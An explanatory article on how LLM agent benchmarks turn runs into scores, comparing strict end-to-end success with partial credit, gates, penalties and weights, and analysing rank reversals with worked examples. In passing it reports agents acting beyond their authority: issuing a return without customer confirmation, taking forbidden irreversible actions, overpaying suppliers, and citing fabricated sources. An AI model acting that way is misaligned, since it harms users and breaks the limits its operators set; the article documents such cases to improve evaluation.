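# Partial credit, end-to-end success and format failures in the evaluation of LLM agents

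## How an agent's run becomes a score

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps, calling software tools, reading what they return and choosing its next step. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with graders attached (mostly programs, sometimes other models or people). A benchmark usually publishes one headline score per agent. That score depends on several pieces of software and many design choices as well as the agent's work, and it leaves out some information about that work. A score that credits unfinished work can rank one agent above another that finishes more tasks. A different problem occurs when the work is complete and correct but the grading program cannot read its format and gives it no credit.

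A fictional bookkeeping job shows where both losses occur. A firm's ledger gives a closing balance of 5,301.00 for one account, while the bank's record of the same account gives 5,238.00. The cause is a clerk's slip: a payment of 481.00 to a supplier went into the ledger as 418.00. The agent must reconcile the two records, post one correcting entry and finish with a JSON object, a piece of text with named fields that other programs can read. The instructions name the three fields. A correct answer looks like this:

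`{"entry_id": "J-2207", "amount": -63.00, "closing_balance": 5238.00}`

### From the model's text to the changed ledger

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this a "trial", and *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) calls it an "episode".

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a ledger by itself. Its first message might contain a sentence of planning and then a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that gives a function name, such as `read_ledger`, and an account number. The harness, the software around the model, extracts the request from the text, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. If the call is missing a bracket, the harness may return an error message and let the agent try again, or it may end the run before the agent gives a final answer.

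Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent by processing inputs and handling tool calls, from the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps, grades the results and adds them up. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, makes the same distinction. A benchmark score reflects a model and a harness together, so readers can't assume it is due to the model alone.

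In the bookkeeping job, the agent reads the ledger and the bank's record, spots the payment and calls `post_entry`. That call changes the ledger, and the change remains whatever the agent says afterwards. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its transcript may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline and can reach the company's database only through tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one state marked as correct for the task and searches the agent's replies for any facts the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two options would save. The agent may look up any number of records and phrase its messages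 freely. It succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of that bottle and its replies contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

### From the final message to a grade

A run ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps or time. The harness then passes the final message to a parser, which is a program (or sometimes a second model) that extracts the gradable answer. Here the parser has to find a JSON object with exactly the three required fields. If there is no such object, the run is a format failure, even if the bookkeeping was good.

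A checker compares the parser's output with the expected values and, in a task like this one, also inspects the ledger. The checker can be an exact comparison or a model acting as judge, and many benchmarks mix the two. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser tasks, uses only an exact check where the expected result is unambiguous, such as a particular name. For other requirements it tries exact checks first, then pattern matching on the pages visited and actions taken, and finally a model judge, so that a correct but unexpected solution can still pass.

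No checker is free of error. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had an expert re-examine 100 decisions by their graders, which combine exact checks with model judgments. The expert agreed with 82 of them. Exact checks can also mark correct answers wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from each change, so the effect of rigid number matching alone is unknown.

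Most long tasks have more than one requirement. A checkpoint is a requirement or intermediate result that is graded separately. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work from XLANG Lab and collaborators, averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. One of its tasks resembles the bookkeeping job. To file an expense claim, the agent has to take the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a new message that arrives midway. The grader checks only the final state, not the order of the steps, because different routes can lead to a valid claim.

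Four checkpoints are enough for the ledger task. Suppose two runs are identical until the agent posts to the ledger. In the first, the agent swaps two digits, as the clerk did, and posts −36.00 instead of −63.00. This leaves the ledger at 5,265.00, and the agent reports the wrong figures in a correctly formatted JSON object. In the second, the agent posts −63.00 and the ledger matches the bank to the cent, but the final JSON object misspells the third field as `closing_balence`.

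| Checkpoint | Wrong amount | Misspelt field name |
|---|---|---|
| The correction refers to the right payment | met | met |
| The ledger has exactly one new entry, in the right account | met | met |
| The ledger's balance equals the bank's | not met | met |
| The output has the three fields with the right values | not met | not met |
| **Strict score** | **0** | **0** |
| **Partial credit, equal weights** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

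Strict grading gives credit only for end-to-end success, so a run that misses any requirement scores zero. Yao and colleagues do this by multiplying a database check by a reply check, each worth 0 or 1. Under this rule, both ledger runs score zero, even though one left the books wrong, with a report that agrees with them, while the other left the books correct and made only a typing error. The two failures also need different fixes. Fixing the wrong amount requires a better agent, or at least one that re-reads the ledger after posting. The typing error would disappear if the harness rejected the object and requested it again.

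A strict zero is defensible even for the misspelling. The instructions gave the field name, and if a payroll program reads the object next, an unknown name would stop it just as surely as a wrong balance would mislead it. This defence fails when the instructions leave out a detail that the tests require. Anthropic describes an audit that found this kind of flaw in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check one particular place, so an agent fails "through no fault of its own".

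Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for a run that met some of the requirements. How it ranks the two ledger runs depends on how the benchmark's designers set up the grader. If the grader inspects the ledger independently of the final message, the misspelt run gets 0.75. If it parses first and stops at the first unreadable output, the misspelt run gets 0 and ranks below the run with the wrong books, which gets 0.50.

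Whoever designs the scoring also chooses the weights, which determine how much credit a partial solution gets. Khanal and colleagues divide one programming task, the repair of a slow database query, into finding the cause (0.25), writing a fix that reduces the number of queries (0.35), keeping the data intact (0.20) and passing the supplied tests (0.20). An agent that finds the cause and reduces the number of queries scores 0.60 out of 1, even if its fix damages the data and fails the tests.

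A process score rates the agent's steps and ignores the result. For the ledger, the agent might earn points for reading both records before posting anything, or for checking the balance afterwards. Evaluators disagree about how much the steps should count. Anthropic prefers to grade what the agent produced and advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that nobody foresaw. But an agent can reach the correct final state despite a bad step. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. Kerboua and colleagues grade both steps and results. They label some requirements as actions (the agent viewed a certain chat history) and others as outcomes (a file with the right content exists), and a task succeeds only when every requirement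 is met.

Benchmarks also use the labels inconsistently. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a laboratory robot, publishes a "process score" from 0 to 100 that credits failed runs for the milestones they passed, so it is actually a partial-credit score. Anyone comparing process scores across benchmarks should check whether each one measures partial credit or the agent's process.

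The last stage is averaging over tasks. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, each model attempts 60 tasks three times. The benchmark calculates the share of passing attempts for each task, then averages those shares. Benchmarks also need a rule for runs that never produce a gradable result. *RSIAgent* (2026), which measures an agent on 82 of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, reports that one task had no valid score because its setup failed, and that it counted as zero in both the partial and strict averages. Without that note, readers could not distinguish the broken setup from an agent that did nothing, just as they cannot distinguish the misspelt field from the wrong amount using the strict average.

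### Why evaluators added partial credit

Strict success is the easier score to explain, and it works well enough for short tasks. It is less useful when tasks are so hard that nearly every agent scores close to zero. As Khanal and colleagues point out, an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks then looks the same as an agent that completes one. A developer who improves an agent from one subtask to eight sees no change in its score. *OSWorld 2.0* abandoned the pure pass/fail scoring of the original OSWorld for this reason. The original tasks took a person about two minutes at the median, while the new ones take about 1.6 hours.

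Both problems, unreadable output and uninformative zeros, appeared in early agent benchmarks. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and listed "Invalid Format" among five reasons for a run to end. It accounted for 53.3% of runs on the database task, where format checking was strict and allowed no second try. Five months later, *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced a progress rate, which records how close a run came to its goal at its best moment, and reported it beside the success rate. The progress rate helped distinguish models with similar success rates. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b succeeded on 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

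In the same study, progress rate and success rate ranked two models differently. On the tasks that required tools, CodeLlama-34b often failed to issue the "finish" action that closes a run. It had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b but a lower success rate. Ma and colleagues count this in favour of the progress rate, which they consider less sensitive to an agent's quirks. A user who needs the task to close might prefer the success rate.

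Benchmarks of 2026 commonly report both end-to-end success and partial credit. The tables in *Work Agents* include both for desktop work, long web tasks, professional documents and tool use, under names such as "Perfect Rate" and "Rubric Average". *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) credits *AgentBoard* with the first finer-grained measure. It defines progress as the share of subgoals a run has met, and success as the special case in which that share reaches one.

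Full success rates and partial scores are defined similarly but differ widely in practice. The best agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Gill and colleagues tested agents on tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Every agent had a full success rate below 3%, while the strongest scored roughly 35 to 70% on three partial measures. They added those measures because full success alone may underestimate what agents can do, but found that the documents with respectable partial scores were often unusable.

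When an evaluation reports both a success rate and a partial-credit score, its designers must choose which one to rank agents by. *sudo L7* computes a weighted partial-credit score for every attempt but ranks agents by the strict pass rate. *EmbodiedLab* also ranks by success and prints its milestone score alongside in grey. Khanal and colleagues use partial credit as their main measure wherever repeated success is close to zero.

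## Why mean partial credit and success rate can rank agents differently

Success rate and mean partial credit can rank agents differently even when the grader makes no mistakes. How much the rankings differ depends on the scoring formula and on how each agent's errors are spread over its runs.

### How benchmarks combine checks

Suppose a task has n checkpoints, and write b₁ to bₙ for the results, each 1 if the run met the checkpoint and 0 if it did not. Strict success is the product:

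b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to grade agents that build and analyse models of beams, frames and other structures. It records every failed check for diagnosis but gives no partial credit for passed checks, because a single missing or inconsistent file can invalidate an engineering result that otherwise looks plausible.

The simplest partial-credit score replaces the product with an average, (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n. Kerboua and colleagues report this average for their browser tasks, but when a requirement fails, their grader also fails every requirement that depends on it. For example, an agent that opened the wrong customer's record and then filled in the form perfectly would get no credit for the form if the designers had declared that the form depends on opening the right record.

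Gill and colleagues average at two levels. In their benchmark, KNOWS, each checkpoint contains several evaluation steps, and a task has about 25 steps in total. They define four measures:

- **Success rate** gives a task 1 if every step in every checkpoint is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- **Average successful checkpoints** is the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
- **Average checkpoint fraction** takes the share of correct steps within each checkpoint and averages those shares.
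- **Step fraction** divides all correct steps by all steps, so a checkpoint with many steps counts for more.

One KNOWS task asks for a slide deck on the history of video games. Its four checkpoints have 6, 8, 4 and 4 steps. An agent that made one slip in each checkpoint would get 18 of the 22 steps right, a step fraction of 0.82. So would an agent that did everything right except the images, which make up the whole of one four-step checkpoint. The agent with scattered slips would have a checkpoint fraction of 0.80 but no successful checkpoints. The agent without images would score 0.75 on both checkpoint fraction and the share of successful checkpoints. Two partial-credit measures can therefore disagree about which agent is better, as they did in the published results for GPT-5.5 without screenshots and Claude Opus 4.7 with them.

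### Weights, gates, penalties and bonuses

Most designers weight the criteria so that a correct file name counts for less than a correct total. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of search agents on financial questions, reports unweighted, weighted and strict scores side by side. It has 123 questions with 701 criteria in total. The unweighted score is the share of these criteria that the agent met. A strict pass requires meeting every criterion of a question. For the weighted score, experts divided 100 points among the criteria of each question. Of the resulting 12,300 points, 2,893 are for computing and forming the answer, and the rest are for finding information and verifying its source. An agent that collected and sourced everything but never worked out an answer would therefore get a weighted score of 76%.

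In a long rubric, failing any one criterion removes only a small part of the score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, with weights that range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. A spreadsheet whose only fault is a wrong final figure keeps almost 90% of its score. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls this quantity "failure score retention" and defines it as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that a panel of experts considers essential. A rubric designer can compute it from the weights before any agent runs.

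Some benchmarks add up scores of different kinds. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, calculate a final score for office and coding work as

0.3 × share of checks passed + 0.7 × judge's rating

The checks are pass-or-fail, and 38% of them only test whether a file or other output exists. A model judge rates the quality of the files from 0 to 4 on each criterion of a weighted rubric. Niu and colleagues count a task as complete only when all its checks pass, but their main results table has no column for the share of complete tasks.

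In a sum, strength in one component can make up for failure in another. A gate prevents that for requirements the designers consider essential. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use the formula

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is a weighted rubric score. Robustness measures recovery from errors that the evaluators inject into the agent's tools. Safety drops to 0 if the run breaks any of 125 rules, such as one against emailing anyone not authorised in the task. Ye and colleagues deliberately treat minor and severe violations alike because, they argue, an agent that takes one forbidden irreversible action is "not partially deployable".

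The main experiments inject no errors, so robustness in this formula is 1 by definition. Every run without a violation therefore gets at least 0.2 points, even if the agent does nothing. Ye and colleagues count a run as passed if it scores above 0.75, so a run without a violation in these experiments needs a completion score of only about 0.69 to pass.

A published "pass rate" is not always an end-to-end success rate. *AgencyBench* (2026) sets its pass mark at 60% of the available score. *EverydayBench* (2026) requires 85%, and also requires every part of the rubric to score at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing this second requirement raises the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs.

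Gates have a much larger effect in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), where failing any mandatory requirement reduces the reward for a banking task to zero. GPT-6.1 Sol made 200 attempts at tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated colleague. It got full reward on 85, none on 112 and partial reward on only 3, so its mean reward (0.439) was close to its full-pass rate (0.425).

Subtracting penalties is a milder alternative. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) first measures completion from 0 to 1, then subtracts a fixed amount for each type of risk found in the run, down to a minimum of zero. The deduction is 0.4 for a format violation, 0.8 for a fabricated fact or source, and 1.0 for an unauthorised action. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed a market-research report, but the grader found unverifiable links in it, so its score was 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20. A half-finished report with verifiable sources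 would have scored 0.50.

Sun ranks agents by a strict pass, which requires full completion and no penalty. Of 2,348 complete results, 113 failed only because of penalties. Inefficiency or misuse of resources was a factor in 92 of them, so the strict pass depends on how an agent worked as well as what it delivered.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early benchmark set in a simulated software company, uses a bonus for full completion instead. Each checkpoint carries points, and the score is

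0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × full completion

where full completion is 1 or 0. A run with 90% of the points scores 0.45, so the last tenth of the work is worth more than everything before it. The paper's stated aim is to credit progress while "strongly incentivizing" full completion, though a score only gives an agent an incentive if developers train on it.

The next table applies five of these rules to two invented runs. The assumptions are that all ten checks carry equal weight, that none covers the forbidden action, and that the action is unauthorised under both Sun's rules and those of Ye and colleagues.

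| Rule | Nine of ten checks met | All ten met, plus one forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 0 | 1 |
| Share of checks met | 0.90 | 1 |
| *TheAgentCompany* | 0.45 | 1 |
| Ye and colleagues, no injected errors | 0.92 | 0 |
| Sun | 0.90 | 0 |

### When the two measures disagree

Take all the runs of one agent and sort them into complete runs (credit 1), empty runs (credit 0) and partly complete runs (anything in between). A complete run adds exactly 1 to the total credit and an empty run adds nothing. Dividing the total by the number of runs gives

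M = S + q × c

where M is mean partial credit, S is the end-to-end success rate, q is the share of partly complete runs and c is the average credit of those runs. The success rate is one part of mean partial credit, and the rest comes entirely from unfinished work.

That second part can be large. The best model in *TheAgentCompany*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% with the bonus formula, which implies that it earned 48.3% of the points on average. The 18 percentage points above its success rate came from unfinished runs, which earned about a quarter of their points on average. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for agents that do research tasks, failed runs still passed 52 to 66% of their test cases. The share of test cases passed exceeded the success rate by 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points. The difference was largest for the weaker models because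 they had more failed runs, even though those runs passed fewer cases than the stronger models' failed runs.

The decomposition also gives the exact condition for a rank reversal. Agent A has the higher mean credit and agent B the higher success rate when

(q × c for A) − (q × c for B) > (S for B) − (S for A) > 0

Agent A can have a higher mean partial credit than agent B despite a lower success rate only if A's extra credit from unfinished runs outweighs B's lead in finished runs. This happened on Rupawalla's single-turn tasks, where Gemini 4 Argon had the higher mean reward and Claude Opus 5.5 had more full passes.

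### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two agents attempt many tasks, each with ten checkpoints. Agent A passes each checkpoint with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Agent B passes all ten checkpoints on 70% of tasks and none on the other 30%.

Agent A passes each of a task's ten checkpoints with independent probability 0.9, so its mean credit is 0.90. It completes the task only if it passes all ten, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Almost none of its runs pass zero checkpoints, so the other 65.1% are partly complete, with average credit of (0.900 − 0.349) / 0.651, or about 0.846. Agent B has no partly complete runs, so its mean credit and success rate are both 0.70.

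| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs (S) | 0.349 | 0.700 |
| Partly complete runs (q) | 0.651 | 0 |
| Average credit of partly complete runs (c) | 0.846 | none |
| **Mean partial credit (M)** | **0.900** | **0.700** |

Unfinished runs add 0.551 to A's mean partial credit and nothing to B's, while finished runs add 0.351 more to B's than to A's. A therefore has the higher mean partial credit, even though B has the higher success rate. Over 100 tasks, A would pass about 900 checkpoints and finish 35 tasks, while B would pass 700 checkpoints and finish 70 tasks.

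When the two metrics disagree, the ranking under a composite score depends on its weights. If the success rate has weight w and mean credit has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.900 − 0.551w and B scores 0.700 for any w. The two scores are equal when w = 0.200 / 0.551, or about 0.36. At w = 0.3, A leads by 0.73 to 0.70. At w = 0.5, the weight in *TheAgentCompany*, B leads by 0.70 to 0.62.

Choosing w means deciding how much unfinished work is worth. In the composite, an unfinished run with credit x contributes (1 − w) × x, and a finished run contributes 1. At the break-even weight, A's average unfinished run counts for 0.54 of a finished one. B is the better choice for anyone who values such runs at less than that.

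Gates can also change the ranking. Suppose the designers make some of the ten checkpoints mandatory, so that a run scores zero if it fails any of them. B's results stay the same, because each of its runs either passes all ten checkpoints or fails all ten. A's mean credit falls from 0.90 to 0.82 with one mandatory checkpoint, to 0.75 with two and to 0.68 with three, which puts it behind B. With all ten mandatory, A's mean credit equals its success rate of 0.35.

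Unequal weights on the ten checkpoints would not change either agent's mean, because each agent is as likely to pass one checkpoint as another. Weights matter when an agent keeps failing the same checkpoint. An agent that always passed nine checkpoints and always failed the tenth would score 0.90 with equal weights, but only 0.50 if the tenth carried half the weight. Its success rate would be zero in both cases.

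Some published rankings depend more than others on how the parts of the score are weighted. Among the agent systems that Niu and colleagues ran with GPT-5.5, Claude Code passed more checks than OpenClaw (0.861 against 0.828), but the judge rated OpenClaw's files slightly higher (0.759 against 0.749). Claude Code ranks higher when the checks have a weight of 0.3, but would rank lower if that weight were below about 0.22.

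Ye and colleagues tested their choice of weights by varying the weight on completion from 0.5 to 1. The ranking by average score barely changed, and its Kendall correlation with the original ranking was always at least 0.93 (1 means an identical order). This is weak evidence that the weights don't matter, because the scores came from experiments without injected errors, where robustness was 1 for every run and so couldn't favour any agent. The ranking by tasks passed in all three trials changed more, with a correlation as low as 0.78, because rescaling the scores pushed borderline runs across the fixed pass mark.

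Weighting groups of tasks differently can have the same effect, even when each task is scored strictly. Sun's main ranking gives composite workflows, one of three task groups, 60% of the weight. In that ranking, MiMo-V2.5-Pro leads Gemini 3.5 Flash, 44.0% to 40.5%. When every task counts equally, Gemini leads, 39.5% to 34.5%. Kimi K3 ranks first under all five weightings that Sun tried.

### Clustered and scattered errors

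Agents A and B differ in both how many checkpoints they fail and how those failures are distributed across runs. The effect of distribution alone is clearer among agents that all fail an average of one checkpoint in ten, and so have the same mean credit of 0.90. If the failures are independent, the success rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If checkpoints pass or fail in pairs, only the five pairs are independent, and the success rate is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With two blocks of five it is 0.81, and if all ten checkpoints pass or fail together it is 0.90. If an agent fails exactly one checkpoint in every run, its success rate is 0.

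With ten checkpoints, an agent with a mean credit of 0.90 can have any success rate from 0 to 0.90, depending only on how its errors are distributed across runs. If the errors are concentrated in a few runs, most runs succeed, but the same number of errors spread across runs can make nearly all of them fail.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task requires two steps, and a single coin flip decides whether each succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds, although each step still succeeds half the time.

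The possible gap is wider when tasks have more checkpoints. In the table below, A's pass probability stays at 0.9 and B's results stay at 0.70, and only the number of checkpoints changes. The number of checkpoints in the last row is close to the average of 27.25 in *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Checkpoints per task | A's mean credit | A's success rate | Weight on success above which B leads |
|---|---|---|---|
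| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | A always leads |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

With up to three checkpoints, A leads on both measures. With four or more, A leads on mean partial credit and B on success rate, and the weight on success needed to put B ahead shrinks as checkpoints are added. In the table, each added checkpoint is another independent way to fail. Splitting the same task into more checkpoints does not by itself have the same effect, since the new checkpoints may well pass or fail together.

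A real agent's steps seldom fail independently, because the agent can recover from an error and one error can lead to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes independent failures as a baseline. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting every step right then falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper also cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After a failed edit, this rate fell to 57.2%, which suggests that failures tend to cluster.

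*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20 of them. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of this difference comes from the grader, which checks only the end of a chain and the earlier subtasks that later ones depend on, so an agent can pass without getting all 20 right. The figures therefore overstate how much errors cluster in the same chains, but they still show that multiplying the pass rates of single steps can badly underestimate success on long tasks.

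Grading rules can also create clusters. Suppose each of A's ten checkpoints is a prerequisite for the next, and the grader applies the rule of Kerboua and colleagues. One failure then removes the credit for every later checkpoint. A's mean credit drops from 0.90 to 0.59, below B's 0.70, although A's work is the same and its success rate is still 0.35. B now ranks higher on both measures.

### What each measure is good for

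Partial credit can separate agents when success rates are close to zero. Six of the seven agents that Gill and colleagues tested completed no tasks, but their average checkpoint fractions ranged from 17.0% to 49.5%.

Partial credit can also provide more information per run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a binary result carries at most one bit. The paper tests a method that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, which saved 95.1% of the evaluation on average with continuous scores and 73.3% with binary ones.

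How much precision partial credit adds also depends on how an agent's errors cluster. Agent A's credit varies far less from run to run than its success does, so about 4 runs estimate its mean credit as precisely as 100 runs estimate its success rate. Agent B's credit is always 0 or 1, so partial scoring adds no information. Even with a precise estimate of A's mean credit, evaluators can't tell how often it finishes unless they also know how its errors cluster.

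Strict success suits work in which one missing part makes the rest useless. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues gave their agents only general-purpose engineering guidance. The agents produced a structural model that passed the basic check in 87.0% of runs, but the model matched the reference structure in only 25.0%, and the whole job succeeded in 22.0%. An engineer can't use a model of the wrong structure, even if the file is well formed. Gill and colleagues describe a similar case in which Comet, their best agent, got 59% of the steps right on a slide deck that was still too disordered to use. The share of checkpoints it passed, 14%, better reflected the deck's quality.

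Incomplete work can be worse than none. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent has to divide $40,000 among three partners. It paid out exactly $40,000 in all 32 attempts, but in 15 of them it gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. A rubric could reasonably award points for the correct total, even though somebody would then have to recover the money. None of the scoring formulas above can go below zero, so wherever an idle agent scores zero, an agent that does damage cannot score lower. The formula of Ye and colleagues can rank some damaging runs below idle ones, because when no errors are injected, an idle run gets 0.2 and a run with a forbidden action gets 0.

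Partly finished work has value only if it meets three conditions. First, the finished parts must be useful without the rest, as when an agent files 18 of 20 unrelated invoices, or finds the cause of a slow database query but not a safe fix. Second, the user must be able to tell which parts are right without redoing them, because otherwise checking can take more time than the agent saved. Third, the user must receive the finished parts. Niu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent generated 20 slides, spent its remaining time checking their layout and hit the time limit before exporting any.

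When these conditions hold, the average checkpoint score is a fair first estimate of the value of an agent's work, and agent A may be the better choice. When they don't, each of the 65 tasks in a hundred that A leaves unfinished could take more of the user's time than each of the 30 that B leaves untouched, because an empty result is easy to recognise.

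## Rank changes in published agent benchmarks

The invented agents A and B differ far more than most real competing agents do. Published benchmarks contain rank reversals, but mostly between agents with similar success rates, and often on too few tasks to rule out chance.

### Near-misses on banking tasks

Rupawalla's *Bank-World*, from October 2026, has 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets an assignment and works alone until it stops. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, it also deals with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions midway. Four models attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 runs in total.

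The reward for a single-turn task is the weighted share of six or seven criteria that the run met. Two of them are gates in every task, so a run scores 0 unless the agent makes the right main decision and carries out the required actions. Because the two gates together carry 50 to 60% of the weight, a run that passes both scores between 0.5 and 1. The reward for a multi-turn task averages two shares, one from programmed checks and one from a weighted rubric, and each task has its own gates.

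The decomposition from the previous section splits each agent's mean reward into its success rate and the credit from partly complete runs:

| Setting | Agent | Zero / partial / full runs | Success rate | Added by partial runs | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 / 19 / 110 | 0.550 | 0.088 | 0.638 |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 95 / 28 / 77 | 0.385 | 0.128 | 0.513 |
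| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 / 4 / 84 | 0.420 | 0.018 | 0.438 |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 121 / 11 / 68 | 0.340 | 0.050 | 0.390 |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 / 21 / 88 | 0.440 | 0.098 | 0.538 |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 96 / 31 / 73 | 0.365 | 0.145 | 0.510 |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 112 / 3 / 85 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.439 |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 114 / 13 / 73 | 0.365 | 0.061 | 0.426 |

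On single-turn tasks, Gemini completed seven fewer runs than Opus, which put it 0.035 behind in success rate. But Gemini had 28 partly complete runs to Opus's four, and these added 0.110 more to its mean than to Opus's, so its mean is 0.075 higher. Gemini also overtakes Sol on multi-turn tasks when partial runs count. Sol completed 12 more runs, a lead of 0.060 in success rate, but partial runs added 0.131 more to Gemini's mean than to Sol's. Of the other ten pairs in the table, nine have the same order on both measures, and the tenth, Gemini and Grok on multi-turn tasks, ties on success rate.

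Partly complete runs earned roughly 0.9 on average for every agent in both settings. The reversals therefore come from how often each agent partly completed a task, not from how much credit those runs earned. If partly complete runs earned both agents the same fixed credit, Gemini would beat Opus on single-turn tasks at any value above 0.29, and Sol on multi-turn tasks at any value above 0.43.

Half of Gemini's 28 near-misses on single-turn tasks come from two tasks. In one, the agent has to resolve three files of hail reimbursements. Opus got full reward in all eight attempts, while Gemini got it once and averaged 0.90 in the other seven. Opus leads in full passes only because of this task, and without it the two agents would have 76 each.

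In the other task, the agent must pay suppliers an authorised instalment and update a review note without losing the facts in it. Seven of Gemini's eight attempts scored about 0.93 because they dropped one fact from the note, that supporting documents were already attached. Opus scored zero in seven of its eight attempts, and in five of the eight it overpaid the suppliers by $21,320. The agents are almost level on full passes, with one for Gemini and none for Opus. Mean reward, 0.939 for Gemini and 0.116 for Opus, is a much better measure of how differently they performed.

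Partial credit can also hide a fault that a user would care about. On a multi-turn task about seasonal funding for a customer, Gemini passed every programmed check in all eight attempts but failed a criterion called "status fidelity" each time, so it never fully passed. Its mean reward was still 0.922, close to the 0.994 of Sol, which fully passed seven of its eight attempts.

### How certain these reversals are

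Rupawalla estimated the uncertainty by resampling the tasks 20,000 times, always keeping a task's eight attempts together. The resulting 95% intervals are wide:

| Setting | Agent | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.363 to 0.662 | 25.5% to 52.0% |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.282 to 0.596 | 26.5% to 58.0% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.387 to 0.631 | 25.0% to 48.5% |
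| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.265 to 0.614 | 25.5% to 59.5% |

Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. Rupawalla made 24 direct comparisons, and only three differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On single-turn tasks, Sol had a higher mean reward than Opus and Grok, and a higher success rate than Grok. Neither reversal is among the three, so the data do not establish that Gemini is better than Opus or Sol on one measure and worse on the other. A different set of 25 banking tasks could easily produce another order.

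The intervals are wide partly because repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. Sol passed five multi-turn tasks in all eight attempts and failed eleven others every time. Its 200 runs therefore provide much less information than 200 runs on different tasks would.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the criteria that need judgment, and Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the same saved runs independently. The judges agreed on about 97% of single-turn criteria and 96% of multi-turn ones. Mean rewards hardly changed on single-turn tasks, but on multi-turn tasks the leader changed. Opus led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 with Sol as judge, and Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 with Opus as judge. Opus has the highest success rate under both judges, so changing the judge creates a third reversal between mean reward and success rate, by a margin of 0.005 in mean reward.

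Mandatory criteria, or gates, make the mean reward sensitive to disagreements between judges. If one judge fails a run on a gate and the other passes it, the run's reward can be 0 under the first judge and about 0.9 under the second. Neither judge counts the run as a full pass, because a smaller fault keeps the second reward below 1.

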